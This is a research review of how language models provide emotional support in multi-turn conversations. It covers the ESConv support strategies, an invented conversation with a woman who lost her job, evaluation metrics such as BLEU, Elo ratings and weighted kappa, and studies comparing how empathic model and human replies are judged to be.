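# Emotional support from prompted language models: where multi-turn conversations fall short, why, and how it is measured

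## What emotional support requires and how a prompted model is tested on it

Emotional support is help that eases a person's distress and makes it easier to understand and work through the cause. Friends and relatives give it in ordinary conversation, and counsellors give it professionally. Recently, people have also turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

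About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, found a higher share, 29.3%, and 47.0% among those in severe distress. Sampling differences may explain the gap between a fifth and 29.3%. The 47.0% is more worrying because it suggests that the people most likely to bring a problem to a chatbot are also the least able to cope with a poor answer.

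### Recognising a feeling, answering it, and supporting someone

Researchers call the person in distress the *seeker* and whoever answers, human or model, the *supporter*. A supporter can be good at naming emotions and responding to them kindly but still be poor at support.

Much of the early work concerned recognizing a speaker's emotion and responding to it. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, built the EmpatheticDialogues dataset by pairing up 810 US crowdworkers. One worker took an emotion from a list of 32, described a time they had felt it, and then talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the label nor the description. The 24,850 conversations averaged 4.31 utterances, so the listener typically spoke about twice. In one of them, the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the listener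 answers "oh no! That's scary!" Guessing the label "afraid" from the speaker's words is emotion recognition. Writing the listener's line is empathetic responding, and the line succeeds if it acknowledges the feeling. The listener doesn't have to make the speaker feel better, and many of the 32 emotions, such as pride and joy, are pleasant anyway.

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, reviewed 146 studies of AI dialogue systems for mental health from 2020 to May 2024. Seven of the ten most-cited systems from before the shift to large language models were trained on EmpatheticDialogues.

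Empathetic responding is only one component of emotional support in a conversation. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines emotional support as a task in which the seeker arrives with a negative emotion and a problem the supporter knows nothing about. The conversation works if the emotion is less intense by the end. The supporter has to find out what the problem is, comfort the seeker, and help them take steps to address it.

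### Three stages and eight strategies

Liu and colleagues adapted their account of emotional support from the psychologist Clara Hill's helping-skills model, which has three stages called exploration, insight and action. They kept exploration (helping the seeker identify the problem) and action (helping the seeker decide how to cope with it). They replaced insight, which means leading someone to a new understanding of themselves, with *comforting*, or support through empathy and understanding. Insight usually requires the helper to reinterpret the seeker's behaviour and feelings, which they judged difficult and risky for anyone without much experience. For the same reason they left out a skill Hill calls challenging, in which the helper points out contradictions or irrational beliefs. The resulting model describes how a sensible friend behaves and is not a standard for therapy. Supporters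 follow the stages in order by default, but may go back or skip ahead as the seeker needs.

Within the stages, a supporter uses *support strategies*. Liu and colleagues define seven, plus a category for everything else. The last column gives each one's share of the 14,855 supporter utterances in their dataset, ESConv.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably with open questions, so that the seeker can put it into words | 20.9% |
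| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Says back more concisely what the seeker has said | 5.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Mentions a similar experience or a shared emotion | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages them | 16.1% |
| Providing Suggestions | Offers ways to change things, without telling the seeker what to do | 15.6% |
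| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or gives support of some other kind | 18.1% |

ESConv has become a standard test set. To recruit supporters for its conversations, Liu and colleagues wrote a tutorial with a quiz for each stage and each strategy, which 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Supporters had to choose a strategy before writing each message. Seekers named their problem and emotion beforehand, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, and scored the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages. Three quarters of the conversations concerned something the seeker was going through at the time. The researchers kept 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations. Those kept averaged 29.8 utterances and about 23 minutes, and 22.1% of them concerned a job crisis. Supporters mostly asked questions near the start and made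 suggestions later, and they used comforting strategies at a fairly steady rate throughout.

Seekers' average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This is weaker evidence that the support worked than Liu and colleagues took it to be. To enter the dataset, a conversation had to pass at least three of four tests on the supporter's side, one of which was a drop in intensity of at least one point. Another 130 conversations passed without such a drop, and the researchers revised most of them by hand after concluding that those seekers had misread the scale. There was also no comparison group. Because ESConv is a collection of conversations that went well by the seekers' own account, it can't be used to estimate how often support of this kind goes well.

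### A conversation about a lost job

In an invented example of the stages, Marta, the seeker, has lost her job as a bookkeeper. The conversation has eight turns, and she takes the odd-numbered ones.

The conversation opens with exploration. In turn 1 Marta writes, "They let me go on Friday. Eleven years, and it took ten minutes." The supporter answers in turn 2 with a Question: "What have the days since then been like?" In turn 3, still in exploration, Marta reveals something she gave no hint of in turn 1: "I get dressed and leave the house as if I were going in. My husband thinks I'm at work right now." In turn 4 the supporter uses Restatement or Paraphrasing: "So you've kept this to yourself since Friday, and kept up a working day on top of it."

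The conversation moves into comforting at turn 5, because Marta says what hurts: "I keep thinking he'll look at me differently. My father was out of work for two years and people stopped respecting him." The reply in turn 6 uses Reflection of Feelings: "That sounds like shame, and fear of how he will see you."

Marta starts the action stage herself in turn 7, saying, "Mostly fear. But I can't go on sitting in a car park. I have to tell him." In turn 8, the supporter uses the Providing Suggestions strategy, replying, "You could tell him tonight, before you have any plan to show him. Would it help to work out the first sentence here?"

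Suppose the supporter had instead answered turn 1 with "I'm so sorry, Marta. That must be incredibly painful, and everything you're feeling is valid. Lean on the people at home tonight, and when you're ready, update your CV and get in touch with old colleagues. You've got this!" Someone who saw only turn 1 and this reply would very likely call it kind, because the supporter names a feeling, reassures Marta, and gives sensible advice. But the supporter asks no questions, so her secret stays hidden, and the first piece of advice is the one thing she is too ashamed to do. She can then either explain herself to a supporter who has already moved on to her CV, or say thank you and leave. The same advice, to talk to her husband, is useful in turn 8, after she has said why it frightens her and decided to do it anyway.

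*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same failure. A supporter recommends a list of pros and cons to a seeker whose real trouble is self-doubt and fear of failing. The suggestion is practical, but the seeker keeps ruminating.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the order of support and advice matters. *When Should Advice Be Given?* tested a sequence of emotional support, then inquiry into the problem, then advice. The study asked 572 participants in the United States and 540 in mainland China to read a scenario in which a friend advises them. In both countries, participants rated the advice higher and said they were more likely to act on it when it followed this sequence. Because the friend was hypothetical, the result concerns how people perceive advice more than its effects. People seldom follow the full sequence themselves, so giving advice too early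 is not unique to models. *Identifying sequences of advice-giving in online military discussion forums* examined 916 supportive messages on 12 forums and found the full sequence in 1% of replies, though forums are poorly suited to asking a question and waiting for the answer.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

A *prompted model* is a general language model that someone steers with text alone. The text may be a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, for example that the model is a peer supporter and should ask before it advises. The prompt may also contain examples to imitate, such as two or three good conversations, or tell the model to write out what the seeker seems to feel and which strategy fits before it replies. Prompting does not alter the model, which behaves as it did before once the prompt is removed.

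*Fine-tuning*, unlike prompting, changes a model's numerical weights by continuing its training on examples or rewards for a particular task. Liu and colleagues did this in 2021 with two small dialogue models, one of which had 90 million parameters. They put a strategy label before every supporter message in the training data, so the models learned to pick a strategy and then write a matching reply. People who chatted with the fine-tuned version and the original preferred the fine-tuned one by 73 to 20.

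Fine-tuning was almost necessary then, because a small model could hardly stay on the subject of the seeker's distress without it. Current general models can do so without fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues describe the field's move towards them. Prompts have also become more elaborate. Zhu and colleagues had a model distil ESConv and 196 failed conversations into a library of written skills. Each skill covers when it applies, what to do and which mistakes to avoid, and the supporter model loads the relevant ones as the conversation develops. The team tested the library on six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without fine-tuning any of them.

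When a prompted model does badly on a test, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Testing with only one prompt cannot show which.

### What the tests measure

The easiest method compares the model's reply with a *reference reply*, usually what the human supporter wrote at that point in the dataset. BLEU, a score that came from machine translation, counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. For example, the reference could be turn 6, "That sounds like shame, and fear of how he will see you." "No wonder you dread him finding out" is a good alternative, but it shares only one of its seven words with the reference, and no pair of adjacent words. The insensitive reply "That sounds like a chance to see how he will support you" shares eight of its twelve words and four of its eleven pairs, so BLEU scores it much higher.

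BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones, such as "dread" for "fear". It represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, matches every word to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. But it still compares the response with a single reference reply, even though many other replies would have been suitable.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared several of these scores with human judgements of the same replies. The commonly used version of BLEU correlated very weakly with those judgements, if at all, and on technical support chats no score correlated significantly. In Liu and colleagues' results, the model that chose a strategy before replying scored slightly lower on BLEU than the version trained without strategies, but people who talked to both preferred it by 51 to 34, a margin significant only at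 the 10% level. Researchers still report overlap scores, often with a warning. For example, *EmoStance* (2026), which presents a method for generating empathetic replies, uses BERTScore as its main similarity measure but adds that such scores alone do not establish superior empathy.

*Human ratings* measure support more directly, but they depend heavily on who the raters are and what they have seen. A rater who sees only one reply can report *perceived empathy*, or how empathic the reply seems. The kind but mistimed answer to Marta could score well on that, because the rater would not know about the husband. Liu and colleagues instead asked people who had just talked to two models which one had explored their situation in more depth, which had comforted them more skilfully and which had made more helpful suggestions, with one question for each stage. Collecting such ratings takes a lot of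 work. For *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) screened more than 600 applicants, trained 50 of them to talk with five models, and ended up with 183 usable conversations.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a human rater. It costs little and can read thousands of conversations, but how closely its scores match people's depends on which quality it is judging. Ye and colleagues object to the usual judge because it evaluates replies as an outside expert. They imagine two people who are both told "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a failed presentation. A resilient person may find it encouraging, while a perfectionist may feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility. A judge that sees only the text is likely to rate the sentence well in both cases.

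EmoHarbor tests a supporter model by having it talk to a *simulated seeker*, a language model that plays the distressed person. Each of its 100 profiles specifies a personality, a problem, a goal and a way of speaking. After every supporter message, one model instance updates what the character thinks, feels and wants, and a second writes the character's reply, which is all the supporter sees. The conversation ends after at most 15 exchanges. A third instance, with access to the character's private thoughts, then rates the conversation on ten dimensions from the character's point of view. Ye and colleagues tested 20 models this way, most of them general and a few fine-tuned for counselling, and concluded that the models were good at generic empathy but consistently failed to fit their support to the individual.

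The difficulty of such a test depends on the character seeking support. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) tested the same supporters with an existing simulator and a new one with more varied seekers, and they scored lower with the new one. The model judge might have marked supporters down because the seekers were unpleasant, so human experts scored the conversations too. The experts' scores fell more than the judge's on four of the five skills, including identifying the problem, where they fell by 1.17 points compared with the judge's 0.73. A supporter's score with one set of simulated seekers is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with another.

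The remaining kind of measurement, *change in the seeker's state*, comes closest to the purpose of support. Studies with people ask seekers how strong the feeling is before and after the conversation, as ESConv did. They need a comparison group, because some people feel better after talking to anyone. With a simulated seeker, the state is a number that a language model updates after each reply. Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark of this type, called SAGE, alongside the overlap scores. Adding the skill library to Qwen3.6-Plus raised the simulated seekers' average final score from 66.4 to 72.1, and the share of conversations that SAGE counts as successes from 13% to 31%. These are large gains on a measure that, unlike overlap with a reference reply, follows the whole conversation. But the seekers were simulated, and the researchers had used the same kind of simulation to refine the skills.

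## Models and people answering the same distressed person

Most of the evidence that language models are good at emotional support comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers take a message from someone with a problem, get one reply from a person and one from a model, and ask readers to rate the two or choose between them without knowing who wrote which. Readers have usually favored the model's reply since the first weeks of ChatGPT, and anyone who doubts that models make good supporters has to explain that result.

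### A single written reply

The experiment that made the result famous used medical questions. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers. Each question already had a physician's answer. In December 2022 the researchers gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the same questions, each in a new session. Three health professionals read every question with its two answers, in random order and with giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed, and rated both.

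The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale for empathy, the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. The raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot also scored higher for the quality of its information, 4.13 to 3.26.

One question came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that it sounded as if the person would be fine, that they should flush the eye, and that they could call Poison Control. ChatGPT began with sympathy, explained how and for how long to rinse the eye, described the symptoms that would need urgent attention, and ended by reassuring the person that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, and a frightened person would probably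 have found it more helpful too.

But the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at longer physician answers, the chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4% against those above the median length and 62.0% against the longest quarter. So much of the lead is associated with length, or with the effort that makes people write at length, though apparently not all of it. The raters were also five of the paper's own authors. A doctor answering strangers for free is mostly trying to tell them whether to go to hospital, so 4.6% is a poor estimate of how empathic physicians can be.

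Later studies have addressed several of these objections and still found the models more empathic. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison in 2025 with a large sample of online participants, who also found the chatbot more empathic. In one experiment covered by the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, patients agreed with the professionals. The 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing the source, and gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18 for empathy and expert physicians 2.70.

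Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the objection that models score higher because they write more. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, they had three models and writers with a psychology background, hired through Upwork, answer the same 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The people and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words, while Llama 3.1 averaged 147 and Qwen2.5 averaged 166. Raters gave the people 3.71 for empathy and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20, so two of the models scored higher than the people with much shorter replies. The posts were also about distress rather than medical complaints, and the writers knew that their job was to be supportive.

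### How large the advantage is

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, most of which used this design, according to a teaching column in the *APS Observer*. All 19 effect sizes it pooled favoured AI-written text, and Gueorguieva and colleagues report an average Hedges' g of 0.54.

Hedges' g is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for small samples. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a g of 0.54 means that the average model reply scores about half a point higher than the average human reply. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a randomly drawn model reply is rated higher than a randomly drawn human one is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a g of 0.54 this is about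 65%, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The advantage is very consistent across studies but moderate in any one comparison, since the human reply would still be rated higher about one time in three.

In health care the advantage looks larger. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, which Howcroft and colleagues put at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. A difference of that size gives a random chatbot reply a 73% chance of scoring higher for empathy than a random human one.

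The pooled advantage of 0.87 combines very different results, from 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints to −0.99 for dermatology questions, on which the doctors did better. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The pooled advantage was 1.03 for GPT-4 alone and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, with a confidence interval for GPT-3.5 that included zero.

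Professionals answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. The model's advantage was 0.48 in one and −0.99 in the other, the dermatology study. Two studies are not many, but both results fall below the average, as one would expect if knowing the patient helps a human writer and most experiments take that knowledge away. People also did better in a second dermatology study, in which coders counted expressions of empathy in transcripts and nobody had prompted the model, Med-PaLM 2, to be empathic.

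Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Fourteen of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. None had the patient who asked the question rate the answer. Most also hid whether a person or an AI wrote each answer, and readers tend to rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), a study from intensive care, is a more recent exception. In it, 30 health professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care. They gave four points or more for empathy to an estimated 43.0% of the physicians' texts and 42.1% of the AI's, so neither had an advantage. The figure was 85.2% for AI drafts that a physician had revised. These physicians were writing about dying patients and may have taken more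 care than volunteers on Reddit do.

Models usually still score higher when the people they are compared with are trained professionals. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, GPT-4 scored 0.97 standard deviations above licensed mental health professionals, although the raters were a psychology undergraduate and an intern. Quartz reported on a 2025 couple therapy experiment in which 830 participants could not reliably tell ChatGPT's answers from those of 13 licensed therapists, and rated ChatGPT's higher on warmth and connection. In *Mind Companion* (2026), the raters were ten licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology graduate student. Without knowing the source, they rated GPT-5.2's replies above the original human therapist's on every dimension. They also found GPT-5.2 consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy 90% of the time, compared with 38%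 for the therapist. This last comparison favours the system because its makers built it around that form of therapy, and the test used only ten pairs of replies.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models do so well because most of their replies follow a well-liked template. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a related explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), where he compares the models' success to the wisdom of crowds. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton asked hundreds of people at a livestock fair to guess the weight of a cow, and the average guess was very close because the individual errors cancelled out. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, that a model's reply similarly "wears off the sharp edges" of what individuals would write.

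If Thornton is right, a model should beat a typical person comfortably and a very good one narrowly or not at all. The fairly small margin over writers with a psychology background (between 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations) fits this, though the results against therapists fit it less well. His account also suggests that the advantage might shrink later in a conversation. An averaged reply suits the typical person with a given problem, and a supporter knows little more than the problem at first but later knows a good deal about the particular person.

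### The next reply in a longer conversation

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that tests people and models at such later points. Researchers at Hippocratic AI, which makes AI voice agents for health care, and at three universities created it. One of them, Desmond Ong, is also an author of the review above and of Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, so these are not three independent groups. The researchers cut off ESConv conversations just after the seeker had revealed distress or a conflict, or had asked for help. People and models then wrote the supporter's next message. In the example of Marta, who lost her job and has not told her husband, the cut could come after turn 3, and each writer would supply a turn 4.

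The researchers left the seeker's words unchanged in 280 of these 300 conversation histories. In the other 20, which they call adversarial, a language model had rewritten the seeker's turns to make the person angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Each history received three replies from a pool of twelve people, some of them crowd workers and some clinicians, and one reply from each of sixteen models. The instructions limited every reply to one to three sentences, which removes most of the difference in length that complicated the comparison with physicians.

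Human raters read the conversation history and two candidate replies, shown in random order and without names, and chose the one that better continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. When one reply came from a person and the other from a model, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and the remaining 17.4% were ties. Excluding ties, raters preferred the model's reply 57% of the time. Model judges also preferred the model's reply, in 53.3% of comparisons, but the result does not depend on them because the human raters showed the same preference.

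A 57% win rate is a smaller lead than one would expect from the reviews, but it includes both weak and strong models. Comparing the writers individually required turning thousands of separate choices into a ranking.

### From choices to ratings

The method they used is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every writer has a single hidden strength, θ. The probability that raters prefer writer i to writer j depends only on the two strengths:

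P(i preferred to j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. In HEART, a decisive preference also counts for more than a marginal one. Strengths are awkward to read, so the researchers converted them to the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess, on which the average entry has 1500:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × (θ − average θ) / ln 10

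If raters prefer writer A to writer B in two comparisons out of three, and B to C equally often, the odds are 2 to 1 each time and each gap in strength is ln 2, or 0.69. Setting B's strength at 0 gives A 0.69 and C −0.69, or Elo ratings of about 1620 for A, 1500 for B and 1380 for C. The model then predicts that raters would prefer A to C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This is useful when there are many writers, but it assumes that a writer's strength is the same with every seeker. If A were best with grieving seekers and C with angry ones, a single rating would not show this.

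The table lists ten of the 18 entries on HEART's leaderboard. The third column applies the formula to each entry and the best human replies. The last column gives the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Writer | Elo | Implied chance of beating the best human reply | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
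| GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 64% | 66 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604.0 | 63% | – |
| o3 | 1587.5 | 61% | 65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1561.8 | 57% | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1540.9 | 54% | 63 |
| Best human reply | 1510.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1495.9 | 48% | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471.0 | 44% | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 33% | 23 |
| Original ESConv reply | 1343.1 | 28% | – |

Eight of the 16 models rank above the human entry and eight below. The human entry is a demanding standard because it uses the highest-scoring of the three human replies to each history. HEART sometimes calls it the "average human", which understates how well the top models did. But choosing the best reply after scoring gives the human entry some benefit of luck, while each model had only one attempt.

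HEART also has a column of win rates, and these tell a more dramatic story. GPT-5's is 85.9%. Yet its Elo rating implies that it would win only about 66% of its comparisons if it met each of the other entries equally often. A likely reason for the gap is that the win rates come from the model judges, as HEART's text explains, whereas the ratings draw on other choices too. For how people see these replies, 46.8% against 35.8% is the safer figure. (HEART is untidy in other ways. Its methods section rules out ties, and it variously gives the number of human raters as 15 and eight.)

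Across 1,125 comparisons, a model judge's choice matched the human one 78.7% of the time, nearly as often as people matched each other (79.5%). Guessing between two replies would give about 50% agreement. When the human raters had no clear consensus and the model judges were also split, agreement between people and models fell to 61.3%. When they disagreed with people, the model judges tended to choose warm replies that had little to do with what the seeker had said. This matters for the leaderboard because critics accuse models of writing that kind of reply.

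### General ability and the character of the replies

More capable models tended to do better. Across 15 of the models, the correlation between Elo rating and general ability was 0.70, so differences in general ability account for about half of the variation in ratings. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Some models fall far from the trend. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and o3 both score 65 for general ability, but o3's rating is 116 points higher, enough for raters to prefer it about two times in three. Claude 4.5 Haiku outranks Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a larger and more expensive model. How a company trains a model to talk also seems to matter.

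All the models in HEART date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have released stronger ones since. If the correlation holds, current models would do better than these did.

The researchers also defined 15 support strategies, such as validating an emotion, reframing a negative thought and suggesting options, and had a language model label each reply by strategy. On a sample of 300 replies, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect). People spread their replies more evenly over the strategies than models did. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people, while for the model families it ranged from 71 points for Llama to 80 for GPT and Claude. Models repeatedly used reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

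These data don't establish HEART's conclusion that models reproduce the form of empathic communication without the adaptive reasoning behind it. HEART prompted the models to acknowledge feelings, and they did. It also set them to produce their most probable wording, which discourages variety. The human figures combine 12 people. If one habitually asked questions and another habitually gave advice, the group would look balanced even though neither was adapting to anyone. Showing that people adapt would require comparing one writer's responses to different seekers.

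Some of HEART's scores also suggest that the best models do more than write pleasant generalities. One of its five dimensions, attunement, measures whether a reply follows the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation instead of offering generic reassurance. GPT-5 scored 91.3 on it, and the best human replies scored 51.2. GPT-5's lowest score, 62.9, was for sounding like a thoughtful human. These scores aren't conclusive, because they came from model judges, which tend to favor unspecific warmth, as described above.

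### Angry and sceptical seekers

On the 20 adversarial histories, the leading models lost their advantage and did only about as well as people. The researchers noticed that people were more likely to acknowledge tension, such as the seeker's frustration or mistrust, or to set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked with cooperative seekers.

This is a plausible weakness, but 20 conversations are very few. If a model won 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 39% to 78%, so it could be clearly ahead, tied or behind. HEART also reports that ratings on the adversarial histories were similar to those on the regular ones for all systems, which seems to conflict with the claim that the best models fell back. And because the language model had rewritten only the seeker's turns, the earlier supporter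 messages were replies to someone much calmer. A writer therefore had to rescue a conversation in which the supporter had failed to notice that the seeker was furious, a situation that real supporters usually reach through their own mistakes.

### Who wrote the human replies, and who ran the test

HEART's 12 human writers included both clinicians and crowd workers, and the leaderboard combines their replies in a single row. HEART states that expert supporters are still better than models at reading a situation and helping the seeker move forward. That may be true, but the ranking offers no evidence for it because it doesn't score clinicians separately. HEART does show that several models can write a next message that onlookers prefer to the best of three attempts by this mixed group.

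The second-placed model, Polaris 4.0, belongs to Hippocratic AI, the company that led the study. Its rating is 7.8 points below GPT-5's, so it would be expected to win 49 of 100 comparisons between them. The researchers also emphasise Polaris's response speed, which they consider essential for a voice agent. The raters did not know which model had written what, so they could not have favoured Polaris deliberately. But a company that builds a product for supportive conversation and then designs a test of such conversation is likely to have the same qualities in mind both times, and blinding does not correct for that. Polaris's rank therefore needs independent confirmation. This problem affects the general finding less, because seven models from other developers also finished above the human entry.

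The larger limitation is that nobody answers the reply. In HEART, as in the single-message experiments, the writer sends one message and the conversation stops, so the writer never has to deal with a bad reaction. The writer also starts from a conversation that a human supporter has already shaped. Marta mentions that her husband thinks she is at work only because the supporter asked, in turn 2, what the days since Friday had been like. A model that takes over at turn 4 can respond perceptively to the secret without showing that it would have asked the question.

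The original ESConv replies, in the bottom row of the table, ranked below every model and had an implied 28% chance against the best of the new human replies. Yet they come from conversations in which seekers reported a large fall in distress. The ESConv supporters were typing in live chats, with a message sent about every 46 seconds, and replies written that quickly often look thin beside carefully composed ones. The supporters may simply have been mediocre, since the fall in distress is weak evidence that they helped. But a plain message can also be the right one at that moment, if it gets the seeker to say more. The onlookers in HEART could not tell whether a plain reply was mediocre or right for the moment, because they never saw what the seeker wrote next.

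## Whether a language model can judge empathy

Most large tests of emotional support use a language model as the judge, and researchers usually check its ratings against human ratings of a sample first. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared five candidate judges with human ratings of empathy and chose GPT-4o on that basis. The value of such a check depends on who the human raters were, what they rated, and how closely they agreed with one another.

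Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough study of these questions, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They concluded that models judge empathic communication almost as reliably as experts and much more reliably than crowd workers.

### Two hundred conversations, 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections and scored them with the questions that belonged to that collection.

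| Collection | Conversations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Short exchanges between crowd workers about a negative emotion | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency (1–5) |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one reply | 3, on warmth, exploring the seeker's feelings, and communicating understanding (0–2) |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal problem and one written reply | 9, such as how validated the seeker would feel and how much practical advice the reply gives (1–7) |
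| Lend an Ear | Four-minute live chats with a simulated seeker about trouble at work | 6, described below (1–5) |

People wrote all the supporters' messages, which matters later.

The three experts were authors of the study. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. Each answered every question about every conversation, or 1,050 questions in all. The first three collections already had crowd ratings from one to four people per conversation, and the researchers recruited 150 more people to rate Lend an Ear. The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed similarly, and the main results are from Gemini.

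The models' prompt began with a guide to empathic communication, which gave seven examples of clumsy support and suggested a better reply for each. The prompt then included three conversations with the experts' scores, the conversation to be judged, and a single question.

### Weighted kappa

Two raters who mostly give high scores will often agree by luck. *Weighted kappa* corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between them with the disagreement that chance would produce:

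κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Suppose two raters score how well each of ten replies explores the seeker's feelings, using 0 for not at all, 1 for weakly and 2 for strongly.

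| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A and B differ by one point on three of the ten replies, so their average squared difference is 0.30. The average squared difference expected by chance is 1.26, calculated over all 100 pairings of one of A's scores with one of B's. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30/1.26, or 0.76.

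Now suppose the replies are all quite good. Each rater gives nine of them a 2 and one a 1, but they choose different replies for the 1. They agree on eight replies, one more than before. But the average squared difference is 0.20, above the 0.18 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.11. When nearly every reply gets the same score, kappa depends on a few exceptions.

In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for long-term emotional support, a model judge and human raters gave identical scores to 86.7% of one system's dialogues and 70% of another's. Yet kappa was lower for the first system (0.19) than for the second (0.57), mainly because people had rated the first system's dialogues so highly. A low kappa can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the replies hardly differ.

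### Experts as the ceiling

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating.

It makes sense to compare the judge with how well the experts agree with each other, because there is no answer key for how much a reply validates someone. If two professors of communication disagree about a reply, a judge that agrees with one of them hasn't made a mistake. The experts' median kappa in EPITOME was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicates understanding, but 0.76 on whether it explores the seeker's feelings. A judge that scored 0.5 would be doing well on the first question and badly on the second. Gemini tended to do well where the experts agreed with each other. Across the questions, its kappa correlated with theirs at 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's.

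Researchers commonly treat the experts' ratings as correct and compute an F1 score instead, but the score can depend heavily on how they divide the scale. For one question about how accepted the seeker would feel, the crowd's F1 score against one expert was 16 out of 100 on the full seven-point scale. When Kumar and colleagues split the scale into high and low, the score ranged from 45 to 95, depending on where they split it.

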